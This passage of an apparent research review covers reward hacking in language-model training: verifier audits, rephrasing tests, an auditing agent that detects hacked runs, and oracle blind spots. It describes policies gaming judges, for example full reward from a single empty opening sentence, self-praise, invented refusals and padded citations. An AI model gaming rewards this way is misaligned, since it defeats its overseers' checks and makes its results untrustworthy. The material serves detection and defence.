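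The researchers also conclude that generous verifiers do more damage than strict ones. In the original runs, this holds only after adjusting for the share of steps from which the policy learned something. Without that adjustment, the losses were 0.204 and 0.232 for the generous "enough features" verifier, and 0.193 and 0.223 for a noisy verifier that misread 15% of features and had a similar selection error. The replications support the claim more directly, with losses of 0.083 and 0.093 for the generous verifier and 0.018 and 0.012 for the noisy one. This is a reason to prefer "both" to "either" when their selection errors are close.

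Finally, they tested the models on real access rules from public software projects. The padding policy had the highest combined score, 0.779, against 0.728 for the untrained model, although the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly everything, so its high recall (0.965) made up for its lower precision (0.702). A score that combines two measurements can hide surface imitation even when it is computed exactly.

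### Auditing test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited the tests that grade computer programs. The training set was 250 short Python tasks, each with about three original tests and about a hundred newer ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The audit score for a task was the share of programs that failed the newer tests, among those that passed the original ones.

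Zhang then trained the model ten times for 400 steps each, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the newer tests in the other five. The audit was a good predictor of where the original tests would reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Yet these false positives did little measurable harm. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward, but on held-out tasks the models trained with the newer tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Only about 48% of the supposed false positives contained real bugs, and many of the others failed because of faults in the newer tests.

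The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On the task with the largest group of confirmed bugs, all 55 wrong programs were different. This fits the earlier finding that a policy carries an error over to new problems only if the error follows a visible feature. Such an audit shows where a verifier is weak but not whether a policy can exploit the weakness. To judge that, a developer has to check whether the wrongly accepted responses have something in common across tasks.

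The audit is still useful for deciding where to add better tests or a second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half the false positives. The training runs were short and the models small, so the same false positives might do more harm in longer runs or with larger models.

### Changing the wording, then the content

A more direct test for surface imitation is to reword a response without changing its content and score it again. If the score falls, the verifier was rewarding the original wording.

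Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied this test to a process reward model. They trained a small Qwen policy on competition maths problems with the model's scores as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never got past about 4%. On new problems, the starting policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472. The share of the gain that came from wording was therefore

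(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Almost none of the answers were correct, so the other 57% did not come from better reasoning. The judge was also rewarding elaborate but faulty arguments, and rephrasing leaves their faults in place. The rephrasing test therefore gives a lower bound on surface imitation. It also needs a control, because rewriting can lower a score for other reasons. Rephrasing the starting policy's solutions as well would measure that effect, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report this for the judge they trained against.

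The test has to use the trained policy's own responses. When the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores of two larger process reward models mostly changed by less than 0.1. A developer who ran only this rephrasing test would have concluded that style doesn't affect such judges' scores.

The reverse test keeps the style and damages the content. Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered the average score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 0.78, but the score from a Skywork model of the same size by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the scores by 0.07 and 0.20, respectively, so both judges still gave solutions considerable credit without the question as input.

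The Qwen judge also resisted a computer search for strings that would raise its scores. But in fewer than 100 training steps, a policy learned to get full reward from it by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The judge looks for the first mistake, and this response had none because it made no mathematical claims. A rule that requires a final answer would have rejected this response. Tests on fixed responses had not revealed the problem, which is a good reason to test a judge in a short training run before a long one.

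To test a hybrid verifier, the developer can rephrase everything in a response except the final answer. The answer-matching rule should then return the same result as before, so any change in the reward comes from the judge or a format check.

### Watching for divergence during training

Once training starts, the most useful addition is an oracle reward, computed regularly on a sample of responses. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the oracle to detect the collapse of their cascade. The sample has to be large enough to show a change. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 responses and 1.6 with 1,000.

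Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the test environment they used for their runs with a planted preference, such as one for self-praise. It can also be used to measure how well other warning systems work, with the score without the planted bonus serving as the oracle. In the six runs where hacking began, the researchers dated its start to when two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring responses with the planted feature.

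They then built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and overall training scores, but not the oracle reward or the planted preference. The agent compared early responses with late ones, proposed a feature the policy might be exploiting, measured how often that feature appeared, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

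The agent flagged all six hacked runs. Its better version cost about five cents per run, and its estimate of when the hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six runs but estimated the start less accurately. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, missed three runs, and showing it the training scores didn't help. A response full of self-praise may look harmless until it is compared with earlier responses.

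The comparison included only hacked runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted preference, whereas an ordinary judge has many preferences. The agent's explanations were less reliable than its alerts. In a run that rewarded self-praise, one version of the agent correctly identified when the hacking occurred but mistakenly described the hack as a formatting template.

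### When the oracle likes the same things

An oracle can't reveal reward hacking that also raises the oracle's own score. The evaluator that Liu and colleagues used gave top marks to invented refusals, so its score rose along with the training reward instead of revealing the hacking. CHERRL's oracle is similarly limited because it uses the same language model as the judge with the planted preference. It can reveal that preference but not the biases that the oracle and the judge share.

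Benchmarks graded by language models can hide damage in the same way. In CHERRL, a policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, compared with 8.5 for a policy trained without the bonus. On IFBench, where programs check whether responses follow instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. Bukharin and colleagues similarly warn that a language model used to check whether their attacks on reward models succeeded may misjudge the same responses, so it can substantially underestimate the success rate.

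A judge from another company is not a reliable solution, since GPT-4.1 also preferred the refusals. It's safer to use an oracle that makes mistakes for different reasons, such as an answer key, a program or a person. People don't have to read much to find a common trick. If 5% of responses contain it, a random sample of 50 will include at least one example 92% of the time. The reader still has to recognise the trick, but Liu and colleagues' refusals would have been hard to miss.

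### What to report about a hybrid

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of verifier errors because, they argue, most papers give too little detail to reproduce or compare the errors. The protocol isn't specific to hybrids, so the table adapts it by separating what a study should report for each component from what it should report for the combination.

| Subject | Each component | The whole hybrid |
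|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Version, prompt, answer-extraction settings, share of responses it grades | How the verdicts combine, including weights and order |
| Errors before training | False-positive and false-negative rates on the responses it will grade | Selection error, signed gap, share of wrong responses that pass |
| Known tricks | Acceptance rate for each trick | Acceptance rate for each trick after combination |
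| Errors during training | Both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end | Training reward beside an oracle reward, score changes after rephrasing |
| Failures | Rate of crashes, timeouts and unusable verdicts | Reward given when a component fails |
| Results | Training runs with this component alone | Several runs, best and final checkpoints, more than one model family |

The checker's settings deserve more attention than they usually get. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found a cascade that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A list of known tricks for testing a verifier should therefore include near misses as well as nonsense answers.

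Studies must measure each component's error rates on the responses it will grade. In a cascade, the judge grades only the responses the rule has rejected, so its accuracy on a general test set is of little use. Studies should also record each component's verdict before combining them. Anyone can then calculate the rewards the same responses would have received if the verifier had required either component to accept, required both to accept, or used a weighted sum. However, a policy trained with a different combination would have produced different responses.

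Training runs with each component alone show whether combining them helped, and Gupta and Joshi also recommend a run with random rewards. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without a random-reward run, a hybrid could get credit for an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.
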